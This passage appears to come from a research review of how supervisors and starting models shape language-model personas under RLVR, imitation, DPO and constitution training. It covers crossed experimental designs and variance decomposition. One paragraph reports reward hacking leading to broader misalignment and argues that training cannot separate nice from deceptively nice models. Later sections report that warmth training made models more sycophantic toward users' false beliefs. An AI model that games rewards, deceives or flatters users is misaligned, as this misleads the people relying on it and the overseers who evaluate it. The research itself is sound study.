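Models can fail to learn a problem even when some of their sampled answers to it are correct. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found this with some hard problems. The updates from those problems pointed in different directions from the updates from other problems, and adding more data did not help.

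This limit probably matters less for personas than for mathematics. A proof may fail because of one wrong step, whereas a single sympathetic sentence makes a reply a little warmer. The supervisor can reward a reply with one such sentence, and later reward a reply with two. A model that is cold to most users may also console one who is grieving, which gives the supervisor something to reinforce.

### Updates that spread to other prompts

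The formula treats each prompt separately, but a model answers all prompts with the same weights. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, calculate how training on one answer affects another. Let $U_i$ be the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability, the direction in which a small change of weights raises it fastest. Training on answer $j$ with advantage $A_j$ and learning rate $\eta$ then changes the log-probability of answer $i$ by about

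$$\eta\,A_j\,U_i^\top U_j.$$

When two answers' gradients align, an update that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely. On a mathematics benchmark, gradients aligned much more strongly for pairs of answers that used the same solution method than for pairs that used different methods.

If the gradients for kind replies align in a similar way, rewarding a model for consoling a bereaved user would also make it kinder to a user who missed a deadline. A supervisor could then change a persona with only a few relevant prompts. But the gradients depend on the current weights, so the starting model helps determine what else changes when the supervisor rewards one reply.

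A forum post, *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, argues that rewards have little control over how trained behaviour spreads to new situations. A model that is nice and a model that is deceptively nice earn the same reward in training and differ only in new situations. The post cites Anthropic's finding that models which learned to exploit the scoring of their tasks became misaligned more broadly, and that different instructions during training changed this broader misalignment but not the behaviour on those tasks. It calls this evidence suggestive because no experiment has cleanly isolated the cause.

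### Imitation and DPO in the same terms

When a student model is trained to copy a teacher's text, the optimum does not depend on the starting model. Korbak and colleagues describe supervised training as minimising the divergence between the training text's distribution and the model's, an objective that does not include the starting model. If the teacher replies warmly 95% of the time, a model that starts warm and one that starts cold will both end up replying warmly 95% of the time on prompts like those in the training set, and the starting model will account for none of the variance.

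Early stopping also protects the starting persona less under imitation than under the plain reward. In the two-reply model above, imitation moves the log-odds at a speed of $2(q-p)$, where $q$ is the teacher's rate of warm replies, so the push is strongest where the student differs most from the teacher. A student that begins with one warm reply in a thousand reaches even odds after 4.2 units of training time, compared with 506 under the plain reward. Imitation is faster because the student learns from the teacher's warm replies and does not have to produce its own.

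Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained the same starting model on the same mathematics dataset, once by imitation and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With 256 attempts per question, imitation maintained or widened the range of questions the model could solve on all six benchmarks, while DAPO narrowed it on four. But with only a few attempts, DAPO did better on several benchmarks.

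Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by solving the formula for the reward, which gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. If raters choose the warm reply in 73% of comparisons, DPO's objective is to raise the starting model's log-odds of the warm reply by $1/\beta$, whatever their starting value. A cold student and a warm student trained on the same pairs should therefore end up as far apart in log-odds as they began.

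A more consistent supervisor moves the student further. If raters choose the warm reply 99% of the time, the implied reward gap is 4.6 instead of 1, and if a judge chooses it every time, no finite shift fully satisfies the objective. Lambert reports a rule of thumb that AI judges are less noisy than human raters. If that is right, AI judges should leave less of the starting persona at the same $\beta$.

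Since DPO trains on fixed pairs of replies, it can raise the probability of replies that the student would almost never write, such as the teacher's answers in *Open Character Training*. Rafailov and colleagues advise that when the model that wrote the answers is unavailable, developers should first train the student to imitate the preferred answers and use the result as the reference model. This imitation training could replace much of the initial persona before DPO begins.

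### Rewards that ignore style

A supervisor can change a persona without having any preference about it. Suppose that a program checks only whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, analyse this case by splitting each output into a style $s$ and a line of reasoning, and assuming that the reward depends on the reasoning alone. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the KL formula gives

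$$\pi^*(s) \propto \pi_0(s)\left[1 + \left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)\mu(s)\right],$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the starting model's success rate on the problem when it writes in style $s$. Styles that go with right answers gain probability. A style that never succeeds loses nearly all of its probability when $\beta$ is small. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that style and reasoning are more entangled than this in practice.

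However, the filter can have only a weak effect on style. Suppose the starting model is chatty 70% of the time and blunt otherwise, and solves a problem in 60% of attempts when chatty and 80% when blunt. Even as $\beta$ approaches zero, the odds of a chatty reply are multiplied by only 0.6/0.8, so the chatty share falls from 70% to 64%. In the same limit, even a slight direct reward for bluntness would eliminate the chatty style.

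Actual training can be much more selective. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on mathematics solutions in several formats, then rewarded only correct answers. Within one pass through the training questions, the models typically wrote almost all their answers in a single format. One model began with 62% of its answers in one format and 28% in another, and converged on the second. When they doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the initial split stayed about the same, but the first format took over and accuracy fell. Raising $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved a minority of answers in another format.

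Training dynamics may explain why the formats converged so completely. Sinha and colleagues derive an equation in which the most common of several equally good outcomes gains the most from each update, so an early lead tends to grow, whereas the penalised optimum would preserve the original ratio. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when $\beta$ is small and a model cannot represent the exact optimum, training tends to concentrate it on a few correct outputs. Huang and colleagues prove, under idealised conditions, that GRPO and two related methods push nearly all probability onto one strategy. An early lead does not always decide the outcome, however, since the 62% format did not win both times.

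Oh and colleagues tested the effect on personas by training copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. In their own method, PerMix-RLVR, each problem comes with a randomly chosen character for the model to play, but the reward depends only on the answer. Two AI judges then scored how well each copy stayed in an assigned character and how well its language suited that character.

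| Training | Staying in character | Language suited to character |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Correctness reward | 3.06 | 2.13 |
| Correctness reward with random characters (PerMix-RLVR) | 3.41 | 2.44 |
| Imitating reference solutions | 2.53 | 2.31 |
| Imitating solutions rewritten in character | 3.31 | 2.25 |

The correctness reward lowered both scores, but staying in character fell by only 0.13, and the model's average over all five role-playing measures rose slightly, from 2.76 to 2.79. Imitating plain solutions lowered that average by 0.66, which fits the expectation that imitation preserves less of the starting model. Oh and colleagues also told two existing models to answer as a kindergartener. A judge found Llama-3.1-8B more childlike than Qwen3-32B, which had been trained on correctness, in 50% of comparisons and less childlike in 33%. This is weak evidence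 about the reward because the two models also differ in maker, size and much else.

These scores measure how well a model can play a role on request, so a model could lose some of that ability while its default warmth and dominance stay the same. Still, the two runs with a correctness reward show that the same starting model and reward can produce different results when the training prompts differ. A crossed design would have to use the same prompts for every pairing of supervisor and starting model, or the effect of the prompts could be mistaken for the effect of either one.

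## Experiments that separate supervisor effects from starting-model effects

An experimenter can measure how much the supervisor and the starting model each contribute to a final persona by training every starting model under every supervisor and scoring all the results in the same way. No published study appears to have done this with several initial personas and reported warmth or dominance, though a few have run parts of the experiment.

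Maiya and colleagues trained each of three starting models under each of 11 constitutions, producing 33 models. These include a gentle, loving assistant and a "remorseful" one that constantly apologises and plays down its skills, so the models probably vary considerably in both warmth and dominance. The published comparison between starting models covers only the loving constitution, but the weights of all 33 models are public, so someone could score them for both traits without training any more. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* describes models fine-tuned towards warmth or coldness, but its detailed results for each starting model give the accuracy of the answers, not their warmth.

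Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters*, paired each of four supervisors with each of four students, all of them Qwen chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each supervisor wrote dialogues in the voices of thousands of characters from Wikipedia, and each student learned to imitate them. GPT-4 Turbo then read the student's conversations and picked the character out of four candidates. In every pairing, it identified the student's character more often than the supervisor's. Knowledge about the character depended much more on the student. The smallest student improved only slightly when its supervisor had 72 billion parameters instead of 1.8 billion. So a manner of speaking seems to pass from supervisor to student more easily than knowledge does. But the experiment could not show whether an initial persona survives training, because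 the students began with almost no difference for training to erase. Before training, GPT-4 Turbo identified their characters in 52% to 60% of cases.

### Splitting the variance

A crossed design lets the experimenter divide the differences among final models into parts. Let $y_{ijk}$ be the warmth of the model that began as starting model $i$ and trained under supervisor $j$ with random seed $k$. The seed fixes chance details such as the order of the training examples. Then

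$$y_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the effect of the starting model and $b_j$ is the effect of the supervisor. The interaction, $c_{ij}$, is whatever a particular pairing adds beyond those two effects, and $e_{ijk}$ is the effect of the seed.

The table gives invented warmth scores, from 0 to 100, for an experiment with two seeds per pairing.

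| Starting model | Cold supervisor | Warm supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Cold (initial score 20) | 10, 20 | 55, 65 |
| Warm (initial score 80) | 35, 45 | 70, 80 |

The warm starts finish at 57.5 on average and the cold starts at 37.5, so the starting model adds or subtracts 10. The supervisor adds or subtracts 20 by the same reasoning. The interaction comes to 2.5 either way, and each run lies 5 points from the average of its pairing. To get the variance shares, one squares these numbers, adds them up over the eight runs and divides by the total:

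| Source | Sum of squares | Variance share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 800 | 19% |
| Supervisor | 3,200 | 75% |
| Interaction | 50 | 1% |
| Seed | 200 | 5% |

The repeated seeds show that seed noise can explain this interaction. Each pairing's two runs provide one independent comparison, so the four pairings give a seed noise estimate of 200/4, or 50. Noise of that size would produce an interaction of 50 on average even if the supervisors affected both starting models identically. With only one run per pairing, the seed effect would have been indistinguishable from the interaction. Noise also adds about 50 to the sums for the starting model and the supervisor, and subtracting 50 from each corrects for this.

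Persona studies often skip repeat runs because training is expensive. *What am I if not an AI*, a forum post, describes using GRPO to train Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B away from identifying as an AI, without rewarding any particular replacement. The Mistral model took on a persona called Maria. A single run cannot show whether Mistral tends towards Maria or another seed would have produced a different persona.

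### How much of the initial difference survives

Variance shares describe the final models and ignore how far apart they were at the start. A second measure compares the two differences directly:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{\text{final}_{\text{warm}} - \text{final}_{\text{cold}}}{\text{initial}_{\text{warm}} - \text{initial}_{\text{cold}}}.$$

In the invented experiment, the models started with scores of 20 and 80. Under the warm supervisor they finished at averages of 60 and 75, so the gap between them shrank from 60 points to 15, or 25% of its original size. Under the cold supervisor they finished at 15 and 40, which left 42% of the gap. A value of zero means the models finished with the same average score, a value above 100% means training moved them further apart, and a negative value means the model that started lower finished higher. With more than two starting models, the slope of a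 line fitted to final scores against initial scores serves the same purpose.

The two measures can seem to disagree. If a second warm supervisor replaced the cold one and left the models at 58 and 73, both supervisors would erase three-quarters of the initial difference, which would seem to show that the supervisor matters more. But because the two supervisors would produce nearly the same results, the starting model would account for 98% of the remaining variance, leaving seed noise aside. A paper that reported only one of these numbers would mislead its readers about whether the supervisor or the starting model matters more.

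The rising correlation that Maiya and colleagues report is a third kind of measure, which compares only the order in which the models rank the traits, not how large the differences are. Training also spread the trait scores much further apart. Small measurement errors reshuffle the ranking when scores are close together, so the wider spread may have raised the correlation somewhat even without any convergence.

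False convergence can also come from the choice of starting models. If a researcher tests twenty candidates and keeps the coldest and the warmest, errors in the test will have exaggerated the gap between those two, and they will usually score closer together on a second test. The researcher can avoid this problem by scoring the chosen models again before training and using only the second scores as the baseline.

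### Interactions that come from the scale

An interaction between supervisor and starting model may appear only because effects are measured in probabilities rather than log-odds. In the earlier example with β = 1, supervisors that added or subtracted 1 in log-odds took the warm starting model from 90% warm replies to 96% or 77%, a difference of 0.19 in probability. The same supervisors would take a model that starts at 50% to 73% or 27%, a difference of 0.46. The supervisors' effect in log-odds is the same for both models, but their effect in probability is more than twice as large for the neutral one.

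Analysing the log-odds removes this kind of interaction. A judge's scores out of 10 may also bunch up near the ends of the scale, but they have no such ready conversion. If a supervisor makes one starting model warmer and another colder, however, the choice of scale cannot explain the difference.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) appears to show an interaction, in which the effect of the training text depended on the assistant's persona. The study fine-tuned a model on stories with two contrasting kinds of character, such as helpful and dismissive ones. Each kind responded to the same situation with a distinctive behaviour, so the model's own behaviour showed whose habits it had absorbed. The default assistant picked up most from helpful, polite characters, but when a prompt made the assistant sarcastic, sarcastic characters had the stronger influence.

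### The nearest crossed results

A small table in *More Than Just Style* (2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to answering this question. The study trained copies of four models towards Feeling and other copies towards Thinking, the two ends of a scale used in Myers-Briggs personality tests. It then counted how often each model chose the Feeling answer on a questionnaire. The letters in the table stand for the models.

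| Starting model | Before training | Trained towards Feeling | Trained towards Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63.0% | 82.6% | 39.1% |
| B | 39.1% | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| C | 47.8% | 56.5% | 41.3% |
| D | 43.5% | 58.7% | 39.1% |

By the method above, the direction of training accounts for 69% of the variance among the eight final scores, and the starting model accounts for 19%. The other 12% is interaction and noise, which cannot be separated with only one score per pairing.

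The convergence measure, the slope of final on initial scores, is 24% for Thinking training, so most of the initial difference between models disappeared. For Feeling training it is 121%, meaning that the models ended up further apart than they began, but this figure drops to 26% without Model A. The two kinds of training left A's copies 43.5 points apart, compared with 15 to 24 points for the other models, and A still stands out after conversion to log-odds. Model A may be more malleable, but a single answer seems to change a score by about two points, and a conclusion that depends on one model out of four needs more models and more seeds.

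The study also tried prompting models A, B and C instead of training them. Prompts worked far better, producing 87% to 96% Feeling answers when they pushed toward Feeling and 2% to 9% when they pushed away from it. The direction of the prompt accounted for 99% of the variance, compared with 67% for the direction of training in the same three models. Under the stronger intervention, the starting model explained almost none of the variance, at least on a questionnaire. Feeling is only a rough proxy for warmth, and the scale does not cover dominance.

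Christian and colleagues crossed starting models with training data and measured agency and communion, which are closely related to dominance and warmth. They trained reward models rather than assistants, starting from Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 2 2B and using one of two collections of human preferences, with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. Each reward model then scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words such as "success" higher, and those built on Gemma ranked communion words such as "love" higher.

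In the run that Christian and colleagues followed step by step, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed at first, then stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. Which collection of comparisons they used made little difference. More data helped, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the gap. In a further test with reward models built on Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000. They add that Murthy and others, who followed value trade-offs in language models through reinforcement learning, also saw gaps between base models narrow without closing.

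This appears to favour the starting model more than the Feeling and Thinking scores do, but the supervisors here are different in an important way. Nobody assembled these two collections to reward agency or communion, so they resemble the two warm supervisors in the invented example, which were so similar that the starting model accounted for nearly all the variance. The experiment shows that ordinary preference data is slow to erase a base model's leanings. Data selected for communion might erase them much faster.

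### Swapping instruction datasets

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used a fully crossed design with repeated seeds, but studied cognitive biases instead of personality. One such bias is anchoring. For example, a model first asked whether it would allocate more than 74% to some purpose may then choose a larger allocation than it otherwise would.

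"Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning" used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction datasets associated with them, Tulu-2 and Flan. It fine-tuned each model on both datasets, with three seeds per pairing, a method it calls cross-tuning. It then scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases and compared grouping them by pretrained model with grouping them by instruction data. The comparison used a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer each model lies to its own group than to the other. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random groups scored 0.014. Grouping by pretrained model also scored higher in a check on Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations.

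Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. It does beat the instruction data, but 0.104 is a low score. Another of their statistics, the Calinski–Harabasz index, converts into a variance share. For two groups and $n$ models,

$$\text{share} = \frac{CH}{CH + n - 2}.$$

The index is 2.753 for pretraining and 1.651 for instruction data. Across the 12 cross-tuned models, pretraining accounts for 22% of the variation and instruction data for 14%. Including the two original fine-tuned models lowers these shares to 19% and 12%. Random groupings would account for 8% to 10%. Most of the variation therefore comes from interactions, seeds and measurement noise, not from either factor alone.

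Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Even averaged over three seeds, the scores correlated with those of the original fine-tuned versions at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, though the originals also used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. Researchers who trained only one model per pairing in a persona experiment could easily mistake differences like these for an effect of the supervisor.

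Warmth may behave differently from these biases. A supervisor that rewards warmth trains that trait directly, whereas Flan and Tulu-2 are general collections of tasks and conversations that nobody designed to make a model more prone to anchoring. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here covers more than the text used to train the models.

### Shares depend on which models take part

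*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) has the largest crossed design. Thirteen models each acted as both student and teacher, giving 169 pairs on each of four sets of problems. The student attempted a problem, the teacher commented on any wrong answer, and the student tried again, up to ten attempts in all. No weights changed, so the study concerns the use of feedback within a conversation. The table shows the variance shares for the improvement between the first attempt and the tenth. Its last column gives the average gap in final accuracy between a student's best and worst teachers.

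| Problems | Student | Teacher | Remainder | Best versus worst teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 85.8% | 9.3% | 4.9% | 15.8 points |
| Programming | 82.7% | 9.7% | 7.6% | 16.3 points |
| Linguistics | 79.9% | 13.2% | 6.9% | 11.7 points |
| Visual puzzles | 96.3% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 9.0 points |

For the visual puzzles, the teacher explains about 1% of the variance, yet the choice of teacher can change a student's accuracy by 9 points. Some of that gap is luck, since the best and worst of thirteen noisy results would differ even if all the teachers were equally good. But the teacher's share of the variance is small mainly because the students differ from each other by much more than 9 points. They range from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, and the smallest Llama gained 0.8 points with its best teacher, while Qwen3.5-27B gained 63.3.

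Choosing more similar students would change the shares even with the same teachers. If the students' effects in mathematics were a third as far apart, their variance would fall to a ninth, from 85.8 units to 9.5. The teachers would still contribute 9.3 units and the remainder 4.9, so the student's share would be 40% and the teacher's 39%.

No single percentage can describe how much of a model's personality comes from its supervisor, because the share depends on which starting models and supervisors are compared. An experiment that trains a saint and a villain under three polite judges will show that initial personas matter more, while one that trains three polite assistants under a saint and a villain will show the reverse. A developer choosing between two ordinary base models and two ordinary judges needs an experiment on models like those. It should report the effects in points of warmth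 and dominance as well as the shares, so that the developer can see how much a different choice would change the assistant.

### Confounds and their controls

Supervisors and students often come from the same model family, as they all did in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Kim and Choi's results with shared underlying models suggest that a related judge may pass on traits that an unrelated one would not. Experiments can control for this by giving every supervisor some students from its own family and some from others, then checking whether the result holds without the related pairs.

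Besides swapping judges, Ji and colleagues tested their results on prompted roles by leaving out models related to the judge. When they excluded answers from the Qwen model that also served as the judge, adding a role still raised expert depth by 0.55 points and the quality of procedures by 0.37. When they kept only the four models from outside the Qwen family, the gains fell to 0.24 and 0.17. Either the judge favoured models from its own family or Qwen models respond more strongly to roles, and this check does not show which.

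Unequal training length is another problem, because stopping early preserves more of the initial persona. Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2. Under GRPO, even equal numbers of steps may not train models equally, because a cold model whose answers all get the same low score would learn nothing. It helps to save copies throughout training and compare whole curves, as Christian and colleagues did with a copy every 1,000 steps. A gap between models that has stopped shrinking is stronger evidence of a starting-model effect than a gap measured early in training.

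Scoring ceilings also make models appear to converge, because two final models that both score 10 out of 10 for warmth show no difference even if one is warmer. Cupiał and colleagues adjust for ceilings by dividing a student's gain by the largest gain possible from its starting score. With their best teachers in mathematics, GPT-OSS-120B gained 15 points from a start of 54.7%, and Qwen3.5-27B gained 59 from a start of 13.5%. The raw gains differ by a factor of four, but the adjusted gains are 33% and 68%, a factor of two. This adjustment can't recover differences between two models that both reach the maximum score. To detect those, the experimenter needs a harder test or a supervisor that pushes the other way, since a very warm model can still become much colder.

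Some of the change may not come from the supervisor's preferences. In mathematics, students gained 20.7 points on average from trying again without any feedback, more than half of the 36.9 they gained with the best teacher. Fine-tuning can likewise shift a persona even when the reward ignores style. A crossed design should therefore include a neutral supervisor, such as one that scores only correctness, and attribute to the warm supervisor only the change beyond what the neutral one produces.

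An initial persona that exists only in a prompt can fade without any training. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested three models, each with a cold persona, a sarcastic persona and no persona, and ran every version through the same 100 conversations of 100 turns. They calibrated a judge against human ratings and used it to score all 90,000 replies on 7-point scales. The table shows how far each persona's scores were from the same model's scores without a persona, early and late in the conversations. The cold persona is compared on empathic language and humanlike manner, and the sarcastic persona on harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication.

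| Model | Cold, early | Cold, late | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 2.78 | 1.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | 3.80 | 3.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | 2.84 | 1.12 |

The cold personas lost between 15% and 28% of their distance from the default. The sarcastic ones lost about 60% in two models and only 4% in Gemini. Changes in the cold personas' replies explain only part of their convergence. According to the fitted trends, DeepSeek's cold replies rose by 0.82 points on both measures over the 100 turns, while their distance from the default shrank by 1.15, apparently because the default replies became about a third of a point less warm.

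In a fine-tuning experiment with long conversations, a cold persona that warmed up on its own would make a warm supervisor look more effective than it was and a cold supervisor less effective. The simplest solution is to train the initial persona into the weights. If an experimenter has to use a prompt, they can measure the drift in an untrained copy with the same prompt and subtract it. The copy must have the same conversations, not just the same number of turns, because Reani and colleagues found that cold personas moved about twice as far towards the default in finance, medicine and mental health as in entertainment.

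## Supervisors that write the training text

Experiments in which the supervisor writes the training text have produced large changes in persona. Most train several students on one kind of text, or one student on several kinds, so they provide less evidence about how much of the initial persona remains.

### From the teacher's reply to the student's habits

Suppose a user complains that their bread didn't rise. The student would normally answer, "The most likely cause is old yeast." The teacher, which has instructions to be warm, writes, "That's so disappointing after all that kneading! Your yeast was probably old." The developers then delete the instructions and train the student on only the question and the reply. The student therefore learns to answer warmly without being asked to, and warmth becomes part of its default persona.

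Imitation works one token at a time. Before each token, the student gives every possible token $v$ a raw score, which it converts into a probability $\pi(v)$. If the teacher's next token is $y_t$, training pushes the raw score of each token by an amount proportional to

$$\mathbf{1}[v = y_t] - \pi(v),$$

where the first term is 1 for the teacher's token and 0 for all the others. If the student gave "That's" a 2% chance of opening the reply, its score gets a push of 0.98. After "Your", the student may already give "yeast" a 90% chance, so the push is only 0.10. Training works hardest on the words where the teacher's manner departs from the student's. Over thousands of replies the facts keep changing while the warmth recurs, so the pushes towards warmth add up. Once the student uses warm phrases as often as the teacher does, they cancel out on average and the persona stops moving.

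DPO can use a teacher's text too, with the teacher's reply as the preferred answer $y_w$ and the student's own reply as the rejected answer $y_l$. Let $m = g(y_w) - g(y_l)$ be how much more the teacher's reply has gained in log-probability than the student's since training began. Each update then moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l)\big].$$

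The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ starts at 0.5 for every pair. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it falls to 0.12 by the time $m$ reaches 20. If both replies are 200 tokens long, reaching 20 takes an average change of only about 5% in the probability of each token, so a slight shift spread over a whole reply is enough to remove most of the pair's initial weight in training.

In this arrangement the student writes the rejected replies, so the pairs depend on its initial persona. A brusque student would produce pairs that differ greatly in warmth, while the pairs from an already kind student would differ mainly in other ways. Because the pairs depend on the starting model, training on them should make different students more alike than training on a fixed set would. It also teaches any other differences between the teacher's writing and the student's, such as favourite words or the usual length of a reply.

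### One warm teacher and five students

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used plain imitation in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the published version of the warmth preprint discussed earlier. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 conversations with people, putting each in the voice of a close, supportive friend while keeping the facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o itself.

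On 1,500 new prompts, all five models became much warmer during the first two passes through the training text and then levelled off. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer. One would expect imitation to produce this plateau.

The warm copies also made more mistakes. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, and about 5 each on trivia and conspiracy theories. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the average gap in error rate between warm and original models grew from 7.4 points to 11.9. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Giving way to users like this looks like low dominance, so training only for warmth may also have lowered the models' dominance, though the study did not measure it.

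As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be terse and emotionally flat. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of the conditions. So fine-tuning alone does not explain the warm models' mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because warm and cold text differ in more than warmth, and because they had to use a lower learning rate to keep GPT-4o's training on the cold text stable.

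Ibrahim and colleagues plot each model's warmth as a curve without giving numbers, so it is hard to say how far apart the five models ended up. But their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, lists each model's accuracy with and without a wrong suggestion from the user, and the difference shows how readily the model defers to the user. The table averages that difference over eight settings, including plain questions, sad users and admiring users. The preprint covers cold training for only two of the models.

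| Starting model | Accuracy on plain questions: original | Warm | Points lost to a wrong suggestion: original | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 70.7% | 70.5% | 4.0 | 7.3 | – |
| Llama-70B | 78.5% | 73.7% | 7.4 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7% | 73.0% | 3.8 | 10.7 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-Small | 83.0% | 67.9% | 6.8 | 9.1 | – |
| GPT-4o | 91.9% | 87.8% | 2.3 | 6.1 | – |

Every warm copy gave way more than its original. By the slope measure from the previous section, about 36% of the initial differences in giving way remained after warm training. The side effects also varied by model. Training on the same 3,667 replies lowered Mistral-Small's accuracy on plain questions by 15 points but hardly lowered Llama-8B's.

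Llama-70B and Qwen-32B were each trained with the cold supervisor and, separately, with the warm one. Before training, Llama-70B lost 3.6 points more than Qwen-32B when given a wrong suggestion. After cold training it still lost 2.9 points more, but after warm training Qwen-32B lost 1.9 points more. How much of a starting model's character survives therefore seems to depend on the supervisor. However, each pairing had only one training run, so the random seed could have produced the reversal.

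Ibrahim and colleagues also gave three of the models the warmth instructions as a prompt, without any training. The loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent than with warmth training. On plain questions, Llama-70B became about 4 points more accurate with the warm prompt, whereas warmth training had made it about 5 points less accurate. So the loss of accuracy seems to depend on how a model acquires its warmth as well as on how warm it is.

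### Eleven constitutions and three students

Maiya and colleagues tried a much wider range of personas in *Open Character Training*. Each of their 11 constitutions is a list of about ten first-person statements describing an assistant that is, for example, sarcastic, poetic, loving or secretly malicious. The students were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and the teacher was GLM 4.5 Air. The first stage is the DPO arrangement described above, with a small extra term that makes the student imitate the teacher's replies directly.

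In the second stage, the student writes its own training text without a teacher. Already partly in character, it answers ten prompts about itself a thousand times each and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, then trains on the 12,000 transcripts. This lets the starting model fill in details that the constitution leaves out. For example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

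Maiya and colleagues tested how firmly the persona was established by having the original model write the first reply in a conversation and the trained model write the second. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had written the second reply. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, measures how recognisable the persona was.

| Student | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
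| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The second stage helped all three models, but Qwen slipped back towards the ordinary assistant persona more often than the others both before and after that stage. All three had the same teacher and constitutions, so the difference comes from the starting model or from the text Qwen wrote about itself. The test only presents the trained model with an out-of-character reply, so it does not measure whether the persona would survive further training that rewards the opposite manner.

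The three students also began with different preferences. When Maiya and colleagues let them choose which of two traits to express, Qwen favoured methodical and formal traits, Llama more colloquial ones, and Gemma excitable, enthusiastic and even anxious ones. Training on the loving constitution brought their rankings of the traits much closer, raising the average correlation to the 0.87 reported earlier. Both the loving constitution and one about the flourishing of humanity made Llama less inclined to choose traits such as arrogance. The constitutions describe only desired behaviour, so the students had learned more than the listed traits.

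This is good evidence that one supervisor can move different assistants towards the same character, but the figure of 0.87 probably overstates the supervisor's effect somewhat. GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the preferred replies and judged which trait each answer expressed, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may make the results circular. All three students also learned from GLM's prose, so some of the agreement could come from GLM's ordinary habits rather than the constitution.

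A constitution and the teacher that acts it out are separate parts of the supervisor, and a developer can change one without the other. Researchers who used a modified version of this method to train Big Five traits replaced GLM with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher and found that the students behaved essentially the same. The written description therefore mattered much more than which of these two teachers performed it. A developer who wants to preserve an assistant's personality would do better to keep the constitution than the teacher, although this comparison covered only two teachers, both capable chat models.

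Side effects again depended on the student. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, the loving constitution lowered Qwen's score by 7.3 points, barely changed Llama's and raised Gemma's by 2.7. Warmth can't be the whole reason for Qwen's loss, because the flourishing constitution, whose assistant tells people hard truths, lowered its score by 6.8 points. The scores came from multiple-choice questions, so they may not reflect the kinds of errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found in written answers.

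### Four ethical constitutions and one student

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the starting model fixed and changed the constitution. They started with a Mistral-7B model trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. It drafted replies to such requests, and a much larger model, Hermes 3 405B, criticised and rewrote the drafts according to one of four constitutions. Three were each based on a different school of ethics: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which judges them by rules and duties; and virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. The fourth, called Subordinate, described an agent that accepts human authority and takes its goals from people.

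Each student trained on 500 rewritten replies and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The rewritten replies covered many kinds of harm in the broad versions, and only harassment or only illegal acts in the narrow versions. Del Pinal and colleagues then asked every student whether it would say each of 360 statements, such as one about developing virtues like honesty and courage. The statements fell into four groups, one for each constitution.

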